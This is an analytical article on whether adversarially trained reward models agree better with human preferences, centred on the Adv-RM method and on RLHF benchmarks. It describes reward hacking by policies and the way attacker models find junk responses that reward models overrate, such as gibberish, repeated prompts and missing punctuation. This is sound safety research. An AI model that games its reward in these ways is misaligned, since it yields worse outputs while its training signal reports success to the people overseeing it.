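# Whether adversarially trained reward models agree better with human preferences

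## Reward models, adversarial responses and how agreement with people is measured

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how well people would like the response. Developers use these numbers to train other language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A program can often check maths answers and code without a reward model. For advice, explanation, fiction and most other things people ask of a chatbot, there is nothing to check against, and training still depends on learned reward models, as Wang, He and colleagues point out in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

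A reward model's most damaging mistake is to give a high score to a response that people would reject. A language model trained to get high scores tends to find such responses and then produce more of them. In adversarial training, researchers try to find these overrated responses first, label them as bad, and train the reward model on them. As one might expect, this can correct the particular mistakes in the training data. It is much less clear whether the reward model then agrees better with people about responses in general, and the answer depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

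### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a mark for the response that someone chose. People supply a choice and no number, so the training needs a rule that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. In the form that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, call canonical, the probability that a person picks response $y_1$ over $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

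$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If one response scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the implied probability is about 0.69.

Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over pairs of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_\ell$:

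$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_\ell)\big)\big].$$

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose the response that scored 1.2, and 1.17 if they chose the other. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing to the loss.

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The loss also doesn't include why a person chose one response over another. If annotators mostly picked the longer answer because it was more complete, a model can lower its loss by scoring length. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with preferred responses in the data without making them better. The model also gives scores to responses unlike anything in the pairs (out-of-distribution responses), but the loss doesn't constrain those scores.

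### Training against the score

The language model that learns from the scores is the policy. It starts as a copy of an ordinary chat model $\pi_0$, and training changes it into a model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values and is zero when they haven't changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized; Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their runs. The penalty is there because the reward model's scores are most reliable on text like that in its training pairs.

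Best-of-n selection applies the same pressure without training anything. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) write the expected true quality of the chosen response as $\mathbb{E}[g(\arg\max_{s \in S_n} r(s))]$, where $g$ is the true quality, $r$ is the reward model's score and $S_n$ is the sample of $n$ responses. A larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. In their tests on a set of Python programming problems, with up to 32 responses per prompt, many reward models eventually picked worse answers as the sample grew.

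In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested finding cases where a reward model and human annotators disagree and training on them, but they did not build such a system. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a simulation to measure how responses can get worse as a policy is optimised against a reward model. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. This is usually called over-optimisation or reward hacking, where the policy gains reward through flaws in the reward model while its responses stay the same or get worse.

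### Adversarial responses, and what people hoped for

An adversarial response is one that the reward model scores highly but people would reject. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, which trains a language model to find responses that a reward model overrates and then retrains the reward model on them. It found long texts with gibberish in the middle that a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model scored well. Such texts matter even if nobody intends harm. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy in RLHF as itself an adversary, because its training consists of searching for whatever the reward model will score highly.

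Adversarial training means searching for inputs a model gets wrong and training it on them with the correct label or constraint. A second language model, a program that swaps words, or a person can do the search. The definition of a successful attack varies with the search method, so attack success rates from different studies are not comparable. In most of their attacks, Tamber and colleagues edit a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reward model and a judge rank two responses in opposite orders.

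The hope that adversarial training would improve agreement with people comes partly from image recognition. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers trained on adversarially altered pictures relied more on features that people also use, but lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Results in language are also mixed. Tamber and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to the numbers that represent words made language models both more robust and better at their tasks, and later work in which making chatbots more robust often made them perform worse.

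### Three things that may have happened

If an adversarially trained reward model stops overrating the responses in its new training data, there are at least three possible explanations, and each needs a different test.

If a reward model agrees better with people, its pairwise accuracy should go up. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the response people chose higher than the other one. The pairs have to be held-out human judgments, which the team did not use for training. The team also can't have used them to decide which saved version of the model to keep, a condition that is easy to forget.

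Another possibility is that the reward model gives less weight to spurious features, which can be tested by changing a feature while keeping the substance the same. RM-Bench, a test set from 2024, varies style in this way. The better answer is sometimes the more elaborately written one (easy), sometimes equal in style (normal) and sometimes the plainer one (hard). In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a strong reward model of its day, scored 92.2% on the easy pairs, 76.5% on the normal ones and 47.8% on the hard ones, slightly below chance. Their own best regular release, with 8 billion parameters, scored 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5%, which they credit to better preference data. They also used a milder technique related to adversarial training. In each round, they looked for pairs that the current reward model got wrong, then pulled similar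 pairs from public datasets for fresh labels and further training. They did not generate new responses to fool the model.

Adversarial training may repair only the failures that were already known. In that case, the attack used in training succeeds less often, other attacks work as well as before, and the reward model's accuracy and sensitivity to style don't change. Protection that extends to attacks not used in training is called robustness transfer, and testing for it requires leaving some attacks out of training.

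None of these tests measures whether a reward model leads to a better policy, which is what developers ultimately want. Testing that requires training a policy and having someone judge the result. The first two explanations may also conflict. If the people who supply the test labels like long answers, a reward model that stops rewarding length may predict their votes less accurately.

### The test sets

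RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used test set for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Top models now score above 90%, and the score is no longer very informative to developers. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that going from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably bring gains on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Among the leading reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, a higher RewardBench score went with a less popular policy.

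RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Most of the labels record whether a response is correct rather than whether people prefer it. Two language models had to agree that an answer was factually accurate, small programs checked whether a response obeyed an instruction such as avoiding a letter, and a majority vote among answers, followed by manual checks, determined the correct maths answers. Malik and colleagues chose this approach because preferences are subjective, but it makes a gain on RewardBench 2 only indirect evidence of better agreement with people.

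The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models, scores on it correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses each model picked from sets of 16 on a range of tasks. It is a rough guide for policy training. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models and found that, when the reward model and policy shared a lineage, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. A reward model from a different lineage often produced a much worse policy, whatever its score.

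The closest thing to a direct test is the human preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues. Its labels are 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. The answers come from 20 models, and the prompts are in over 121 languages. The accuracy figure leaves out ties.

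Frick and colleagues also ran the expensive experiment whose results the other test sets try to predict. They used each of nine reward models to choose the training pairs for a separate copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 votes. Five policies rated above the untouched Llama. The other four rated slightly below it, within the margin of error, so training with almost half of these well-regarded reward models produced no improvement that users could notice. Accuracy on the PPE votes predicted the policies' ranking better than any other metric they tried. This evidence is thin because it covers only nine reward models, one base model and one training method, but few other studies have anything like it.

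User votes are flawed too, partly because they can favor longer responses. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which also ranks models by user votes, response length had a positive weight in the votes, with a coefficient of 0.17 in one stage and 0.39 in the next. One model led another by 93 rating points on the raw votes, but the two were level after a statistical adjustment for style. Some of the preference for length may be deserved, since longer answers can be more complete. Still, a reward model trained to predict such votes is likely to learn to favor length as well as quality, and doing so will raise its score on a test built from them.

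### Stand-ins for people

Because votes are slow and costly to collect, many studies use a substitute. One is the gold reward model used in simulations, which gives unlimited free judgments and is correct by definition within the simulation. But it is also a reward model and can have flaws of its own. Bukharin and colleagues use Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model in their simulation, and Adv-RM exposed that same model's tendency to score gibberish highly. If a smaller reward model shares a flaw with the gold model, the simulation will not detect it.

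The other substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that compares two responses in place of a person. The order of presentation can sway such judges, so careful studies run every comparison in both orders. On the PPE votes in 2024, the best judge, an ensemble of several models, agreed with the human voter 68.6% of the time, about two percentage points more than the best reward model. Judges have surely improved since. Adversarial work poses a further problem because its texts were made to fool language models. Bukharin and colleagues warn that their judges may have been fooled too, which would make their count of successful attacks too low.

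### The ceiling

People disagree with one another, and no reward model can agree with all of them. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of about 63% for agreement between annotators on Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. One can turn such a figure into a ceiling. *TripScore* (2025), on judging travel plans, assumes that each annotator reports the true preference with probability $r$ and otherwise errs at random among the other $K-1$ options. Two annotators then agree with probability

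$$A = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{K-1}.$$

With three options and 71.7% agreement, $r$ is 83.9%, so even a perfect model would match a single annotator only 83.9% of the time. With two options and 63% agreement, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 75.5%.

Noise of this kind also shrinks measured improvements. If $a$ is the model's agreement with the true preference, its measured accuracy in the two-option case is $ar + (1-a)(1-r)$. Each point of real improvement therefore raises measured accuracy by only $2r-1$ points, or about half a point when $r$ is 0.755. An adversarially trained reward model could get noticeably better while its measured accuracy barely changed.

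The assumption of random error is generous, though. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators differ systematically in their values and in how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. If so, there may be no single true preference for the model to find. A simpler approach is to collect several judgments per pair and measure how often one person agrees with the group. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' opinions on AI-made graphics, reports 74.1% agreement for panels of five and treats any model score above 78% as a probable sign of leaked test data. These figures are specific to graphic design, and PPE has only one vote per comparison, so PPE's ceiling is unknown.

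### How often reward models predict votes now

In 2024, the best reward model on the PPE votes, Athene-RM-70B, scored 66.6%, and most open models scored between 59% and 64%. A year later, Liu and colleagues reported 77.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and 79.8% for an experimental variant trained on more data. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 70.6%.

That Qwen3 version looks weaker on fresh votes. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside an unreleased reward model from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, on comparisons where human voters had picked a clear winner.

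| Kind of prompt | Arena's own reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The samples are small, from 120 to 376 pairs, so each figure could be off by five points or more, but 59.6% on everyday questions is still far below 70.6% on PPE. The newer pairs may be harder. Some of the PPE votes, or very similar data, may also have been in public training sets by then; Frick and colleagues had called such leakage "a very real possibility". *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports a similar gap for the Llama version, with 79.6% on the Chinese part of PPE but 64.0% on a private set of human-labelled question-answering pairs. Arena's model was trained on over five million human preference pairs and has four times the parameters. If those pairs came largely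 from Arena's own users, it will also have learned their habits, good and bad.

As of late 2026, a good reward model correctly predicts an individual user's vote roughly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the prompts and on how new the test is. Any effect of adversarial training would have to be measured against that baseline.

### Why accuracy can miss a repair that matters

If 20 of the 10,000 human-labelled pairs in a test set contain a response that exploits some flaw in the reward model, adversarial training that removes the flaw completely will raise accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and by less if the model already had some of those pairs right. With 10,000 pairs, the sampling error on an accuracy near 70% is about 0.9 points either way. Comparing the old and new models on the same pairs is a more sensitive test, but retraining also changes results on other pairs for reasons unrelated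 to the flaw. Liu and colleagues saw a gain of 0.1 points in average benchmark score from one of their methods and said it might be due only to randomness in training.

The flaw has a larger effect when the reward model is used to select the best of $n$ responses. Suppose 1 in 500 of the policy's responses has the flaw, and a flawed response always gets the highest score. The chance that a flawed response is selected is then the chance that the sample contains at least one, $1 - (1 - 1/500)^n$. This is about 3% for best-of-16 and about 86% for best-of-1,000. With best-of-1,000, the user would therefore see a flawed response for most prompts, even though the flaw barely affected the accuracy figure.

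Policy training can have the same effect without a large sample. The policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.05$ and a flaw adds only 0.4 points of reward, half the gap between the two responses in the example with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the flaw multiplies a response's relative weight by $e^8$, or roughly 3,000. If all other responses score alike, flawed responses that were 1 in 500 under $\pi_0$ become about 86% of what the optimal policy writes. Real training runs stop well short of that optimum, but they move towards it.

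Some evidence suggests that weak spots matter in practice, as they do in the arithmetic. Frick and colleagues broke accuracy down by type of prompt and found that a reward model's accuracy on its worst types predicted the trained policy's popularity better than its average accuracy did. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain during training. If the accuracy score is unchanged after adversarial training, the repair could therefore be worthless or very valuable. To find out which, researchers have to use the reward model to select responses or train a policy, then have people read the responses that win.

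## Adv-RM: a language model trained to find responses the reward model overrates

Adv-RM partly carries out that test. In early 2025, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech trained policies against their retrained reward models to see whether reward hacking started later. People judged some of the attacks, while LLM judges and other reward models did the rest of the judging.

### How the attack works

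Adv-RM searches for mistakes in one reward model, the target, and uses a second, the checker, for comparison. Their scores, $R_1$ for the target and $R_2$ for the checker, are each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A separate language model, the attacker, writes the responses. It starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, and is then trained with reinforcement learning.

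The obvious goal for the attacker is to make the two scores differ as much as possible while keeping the target's score above a threshold $T(x)$. This threshold is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to prompt $x$, so an attack has to outscore an ordinary answer. The trouble is that two reward models can both score a response highly and differ only on how highly, and such a response is no use as an example of a bad one. Bukharin and colleagues therefore had the attacker maximise $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. The attacker's full reward, as they evidently intended it, is

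$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-25 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The deduction of 25 is meant to keep the attacker above the threshold. One of the two minus signs in the paper's definition of it is almost certainly a mistake. The second line of the formula has $R_1 - C$ and the appendix sets $C=-25$, which together would add 25 points for failing, but the text says the reward in the second case should always be lower than in the first.

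Suppose the prompt is a question about getting a wine stain out of a shirt, and the attacker writes two sensible sentences followed by a paragraph of random words. The target scores ordinary answers to this prompt 0.2 on average. It scores the attack 0.6, while the checker scores it −1.5. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward is $0.6 - 10 \times (-1.5) = 15.6$. If the checker had scored the response 0.5, the reward would have been −4.4. If the target had scored it only 0.1, the response would have missed the threshold and the reward would have been −24.9. With the signs as printed, the reward for missing the threshold would have been 25.1, more than for the successful attack, and the attacker would have learned to write text that the target scores badly.

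Once a response is over the threshold, raising the target's score by another 0.1 adds 0.1 points to the attacker's reward, while lowering the checker's score by 0.1 adds a whole point. Nearly all the attacker's incentive is therefore to lower the checker's score as far as possible while keeping the target's score above the threshold.

During training, the attacker writes four responses to each prompt and learns to favor the ones that earn more reward than the others. Bukharin and colleagues collect the responses from the whole run and keep those that the target scores above $T(x)$ and whose value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If the values for ordinary responses follow a bell curve, only about 1 ordinary response in 40 would pass the second condition.

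The first trial was a simulation in which the gold reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, relabelled HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of preference pairs from NVIDIA. The target and the checker were both 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on those labels, and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. An attack met the strict definition of success if the target scored it above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On prompts not used to train the attacker, Adv-RM met this definition on every prompt when the best of four attempts was counted. Two other methods never met it: TextFooler, an older program that swaps words for synonyms, and rewriting responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose.

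The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method had a strict success rate of 92.9% on the training prompts. This fell to 73.3% without the filter and to 16.4% with equal weights for the two reward models. Without the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the attacker then wrote text that both models scored badly.

### When disagreement is a sign of low quality

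Adv-RM assumes that a response is probably bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in the simulation by comparing disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, where disagreement was useless as a sign of quality, but −0.70 on the attacker's responses.

This is probably because ordinary responses resemble the training data, so both models score them roughly right, and the small gaps between their scores come from chance differences in training, which can affect good and bad responses alike. An attack is designed to keep the target's score in the normal range, so the gap can be large only if the checker's score is very low. The correlation of −0.70 then means that the gold model mostly gave low scores to the same texts as the checker. This is reassuring about the checker, but it is weaker evidence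 about disagreement in general.

The filter depends on the checker even more heavily, because it uses the weighted difference $R_1 - \lambda R_2$. If the two scores have equal spread and correlation $\rho$, the correlation between this difference and $-R_2$ is

$$\frac{\lambda-\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2-2\lambda\rho}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\lambda^2}},$$

which is at least 0.995 when $\lambda = 10$, whatever $\rho$ is. In practice, the filter picks out responses that the checker scores near the bottom of its range and the target scores above average. Retraining on them mostly teaches the target to copy the checker's worst scores.

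Other researchers have found disagreement between reward models to be a weak or moderate signal of error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which uncertainty estimates from a group of reward models were only weakly related to their errors. Choosing new training examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. In a larger test, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) found disagreement somewhat more informative. Their paper, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, describes training five models to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They checked the models' average prediction against the judgment of a language model, which they used in place of human judges. The two differed on 24.3% of 37,614 held-out comparisons. This error rate was 8.0% in the tenth of comparisons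 where the five models disagreed least, and 40.6% in the tenth where they disagreed most.

These results support ignoring all but extreme disagreement, as Adv-RM does. But even in the most disputed tenth of comparisons, the five models' average was right more often than wrong. Disputed comparisons are good ones to send to human annotators, as Formenti and colleagues propose, but Adv-RM assigns the labels automatically.

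### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard: a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron that had been the gold model in the simulation, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron was the checker for the other two, and when it was the target, the checker was an unreleased NVIDIA model. An attack now succeeded if the target ranked the adversarial response above another response and a judge ranked it below.

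Four people judged about 50 pairs for each method, without knowing which method had produced which response. They could mark two responses as similar in quality. The language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B judged attacks on 128 prompts. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

| Target and attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
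|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Skywork 27B, TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 70B, TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| Nemotron 340B, TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The human figures for the two Nemotron models could be off by 10 or 11 points either way, but the gap between Adv-RM and TextFooler is far too large to be due to chance. Bukharin and colleagues also tried training policies against each target for three times the length that gave the best results. People counted only 18% to 24% of these policies' responses as successful attacks.

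The attacker found a different weakness in each model. Skywork gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron to text without punctuation, and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron to gibberish, as described above. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, apart from some weak transfer involving Skywork. This is partly a result of the search itself, because the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron was the checker for the other two models and the attacker got a higher reward for responses that did not fool it.

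The LLM judges' success rates were sometimes far above or below the human ones. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, while people confirmed 83%. DeepSeek-R1 was much closer on those attacks, but it counted 56% of TextFooler's attacks on Skywork as successes, while people counted 20%. Perhaps it penalized small damage from the swapped words where people saw a tie. The judges' figures will also have been lowered by the rule that a verdict counted as no preference if it changed with the order of the responses. A success rate based on a single LLM judge could be wrong by tens of points, in a direction that is hard to predict.

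The threshold for calling a response "overrated" is the average score of an 8-billion-parameter chat model's answers. The attacks show that these reward models can rank junk above a mediocre answer, which is a problem in itself, but an attack could meet the threshold and still score below a strong model's answer. Because a language model writes the attacks, they also stay close to natural language, as *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out, so the search leaves out many stranger strings that might score well.

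### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues turn an attack into training data by pairing it with an ordinary response to the same prompt, with the ordinary response labeled as chosen and the attack as rejected. They use only ordinary responses that the target scores above its average for that prompt, to avoid using a poor answer as the chosen response. The target originally scored the attack higher in every pair, so each pair records a mistake by the target if the label is right.

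Adv-RM adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It then trains a new attacker against that reward model, adds what the attacker finds to the data, and trains the reward model again. The process stops after two rounds because the attack no longer works.

This is better evidence than showing that a reward model now rejects the 1,000 responses in its training data, because the attacker could look for new weaknesses each time and stopped finding them. But it used the same kind of search each time, and the researchers did not report attacking the retrained models with other methods, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the robustness transfers to other attacks. The attacker may also have failed because retraining made the target score odd text more like the checker does. There would then be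 fewer disagreements to find, including in cases where both models are wrong.

In the simulation, policies performed best when the reward model's training data included around 1,000 attacks, and adding more lowered their final performance. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar to one another and that the reward model overfitted to them. That seems plausible because each of the leading models had its own characteristic failure, and once an attacker finds one trick that works, its training does little to push it toward others.

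Adv-RM takes much more computing than ordinary RLHF. In the paper's setup, ordinary RLHF takes 224 hours on A100 chips, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 224 hours, 192 to train an attacker and 32 to retrain the reward model. Two rounds bring the total to 672 hours, three times as much as ordinary RLHF.

The researchers retrained only their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, not any of the three leading models. The experiments therefore don't show whether the same method would stop Skywork from favoring responses that repeat the prompt, or make the larger Nemotron take punctuation into account.

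### The effect on accuracy

The only accuracy results are from RewardBench, for reward models trained on the real HelpSteer2 preferences.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Adv-RM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.21 | 96.09 | −1.12 |
| Chat-Hard | 61.18 | 64.04 | +2.86 |
| Safety | 85.41 | 85.14 | −0.27 |
| Reasoning | 89.38 | 90.70 | +1.32 |
| Overall | 83.29 | 83.99 | +0.70 |

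The gain on Chat-Hard is the most interesting because many pairs in that set compare a correct answer with a polished one that misses the instruction. A reward model that relied less on surface features should do better there. But the gain is only 13 more correct pairs out of 456, and the loss on Chat is 4 pairs out of 358. Retraining the same model with a different seed might produce differences of that size.

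Bukharin and colleagues also scored each reward model on RewardBench every ten training steps and kept the version that scored highest, so RewardBench wasn't a held-out test. Reporting the best of many scores inflates the results for both models and makes a difference of 0.7 points hard to interpret, particularly if one method had more versions to choose from.

Even a clean gain on RewardBench would be only indirect evidence about human preferences. *RewardBench* (Lambert et al., 2025) describes building comparisons in which one answer is better for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Adv-RM's reward models might have improved on such pairs without getting better at predicting what users choose, or the reverse. A test on human votes, such as those in PPE, would have been more informative and would have taken almost no compute compared with the training.

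So there is no good evidence here that agreement with people rose, and little sign that it fell, though adding 1,000 strange examples to the training data could well have lowered it.

### Policies trained against the new reward model

The strongest evidence for Adv-RM is the performance of policies trained against its reward model. In the simulation, policies trained against the ordinary reward model reached their best gold scores after about 50 steps and then declined, while those trained against the Adv-RM reward model kept most of their gains. The Adv-RM policies also did at least as well as policies trained against a group of reward models, whether the group's score was the average or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. But their best gold score was only slightly higher than that of ordinary training, so the improvement was mainly that they lost less of their gains as training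 continued.

With real preference data, ordinary training peaked at around 80 steps. Policies trained with Adv-RM continued to improve on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained the ordinary way. RRM, which adds comparisons with responses taken from other prompts, also performed well, but its policies were less stable.

A developer with a reliable outside judge could get some of Adv-RM's benefit by stopping the ordinary run at step 80. Adv-RM is most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop, which is probably the case in most real training runs on open-ended tasks.

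On real data, the judges were Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, using 128 held-out prompts, and no people compared the policies. The Nemotron model rewards gibberish, and Llama 405B missed most of those attacks. All three judges favored Adv-RM, which is some evidence in its favor because they are unlikely to have exactly the same blind spots. A few hundred human comparisons would have been much stronger evidence.

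Length is the only superficial feature for which there is any direct evidence. In the simulation, policies trained against the Adv-RM reward model showed little length hacking, meaning that they did not keep raising their scores by making responses longer. This is encouraging, but the result covers only policies in one setting, and Bukharin and colleagues did not test whether the reward model itself would prefer the longer of two equally good answers. The attacks may have been long, in which case retraining would have made the reward model favor length less.

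It is also a little puzzling that the method helps policies, because they rarely produce anything like the attacks. In the simulation, even policies trained for three times too long mostly wrote good responses with minor faults such as too much formatting, and only 1% to 3% of their attempts met the strict definition of a successful attack. The extra pairs may teach the reward model to give lower scores to anything far from an ordinary response. That would discourage a policy from writing strange text, much as a larger KL penalty would, without making the reward model any better at choosing between two normal answers. It would also explain why RRM does well, since an answer to a different question is also an odd response. The nearly flat RewardBench score fits this explanation, though no experiment tests it directly.

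### Who decided that the attacks were bad?

Bukharin and colleagues did not have people label the 1,000 added pairs. They assume that any response that passes the filter is worse than an ordinary one, and they justify this by the attack's high success rate. The assumption saves the cost of annotation and is obviously safe when the response is gibberish.

Assuming that the ordinary response is better than the attack is less safe in general. On the two Nemotron models, people did not prefer the ordinary response in 17% and 21% of cases. Some of those will have been ties, which do less harm than a reversed label. People also judged attacks on the three leading models, while the retraining used attacks on the smaller ones. In the simulation, the gold model confirmed nearly all of the attacks, but it had also supplied the labels used to train the checker.

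If a fifth of the labels were doubtful, about 200 of the 1,000 pairs would be affected, and the errors might not be random. They would tend to involve responses that people found acceptable but the checker scored very badly. Suppose the attacker writes a correct, useful answer with no commas or full stops. The checker gives it a very low score because of its form, the filter accepts it, and the retrained model learns to prefer a vaguer answer with proper punctuation. Adversarial training would then have increased the reward model's reliance on style.

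Formenti and colleagues give an idea of how often disagreement is a false alarm. They trained two language models in a game where one writes a response and the other writes an alternative that makes five preference models disagree about the pair. Their stand-in for human judgment showed that the group was wrong on only 29.7% of the comparisons flagged for unusually high disagreement. Adv-RM's labels are probably right much more often, because the game has no equivalent of Adv-RM's very low checker score, but the result is still a good reason to check them. Formenti and colleagues describe the comparisons they found as candidates for annotation, and say that it "remains to be established" whether correcting them makes a preference model more robust.

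Annotators could check Adv-RM's labels fairly easily by reading all 1,000 pairs, or a sample, before the retraining. This would probably cost little compared with 448 extra hours on A100 chips.

### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a mistake that the target and the checker both make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In fact, the attacker's reward steers it away from such mistakes. Write each score as the response's true quality $q$, plus an error $c$ that both models share, plus an error of its own:

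$$R_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad R_2 = q + c + u_2.$$

The quantity that the attacker maximises is then

$$R_1-\lambda R_2 = -(\lambda-1)(q+c) + u_1-\lambda u_2.$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward falls by nine points for every point by which both models overrate a response. Between two equally bad responses that pass the threshold, training therefore favors the one that only the target model overrates. But flaws shared by many reward models are arguably more serious, because switching to another reward model won't help.

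Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by every reward model can't be identified from the models' scores alone, no matter how many models are added. If the true quality of some responses were lower and every model's error on them were higher by the same amount, the scores and the disagreements between models would stay the same. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers.

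Shared errors are also common in practice. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from five separately pretrained language models, then trained policies against the group. The policies still hacked the reward. On a chatbot task, the share of answers in list format rose to about half, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models mostly rewarded the same behaviors, so disagreement between them was a poor sign of reward hacking.

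Those models at least had different pretraining. In Adv-RM's simulation, the target and checker shared pretraining and preference data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same responses. The checkers for the three leading models were more independent, especially for Skywork, which is built on Google's Gemma rather than Llama. Even so, two reward models could easily both have learned from human preference data to score lists or longer responses higher.

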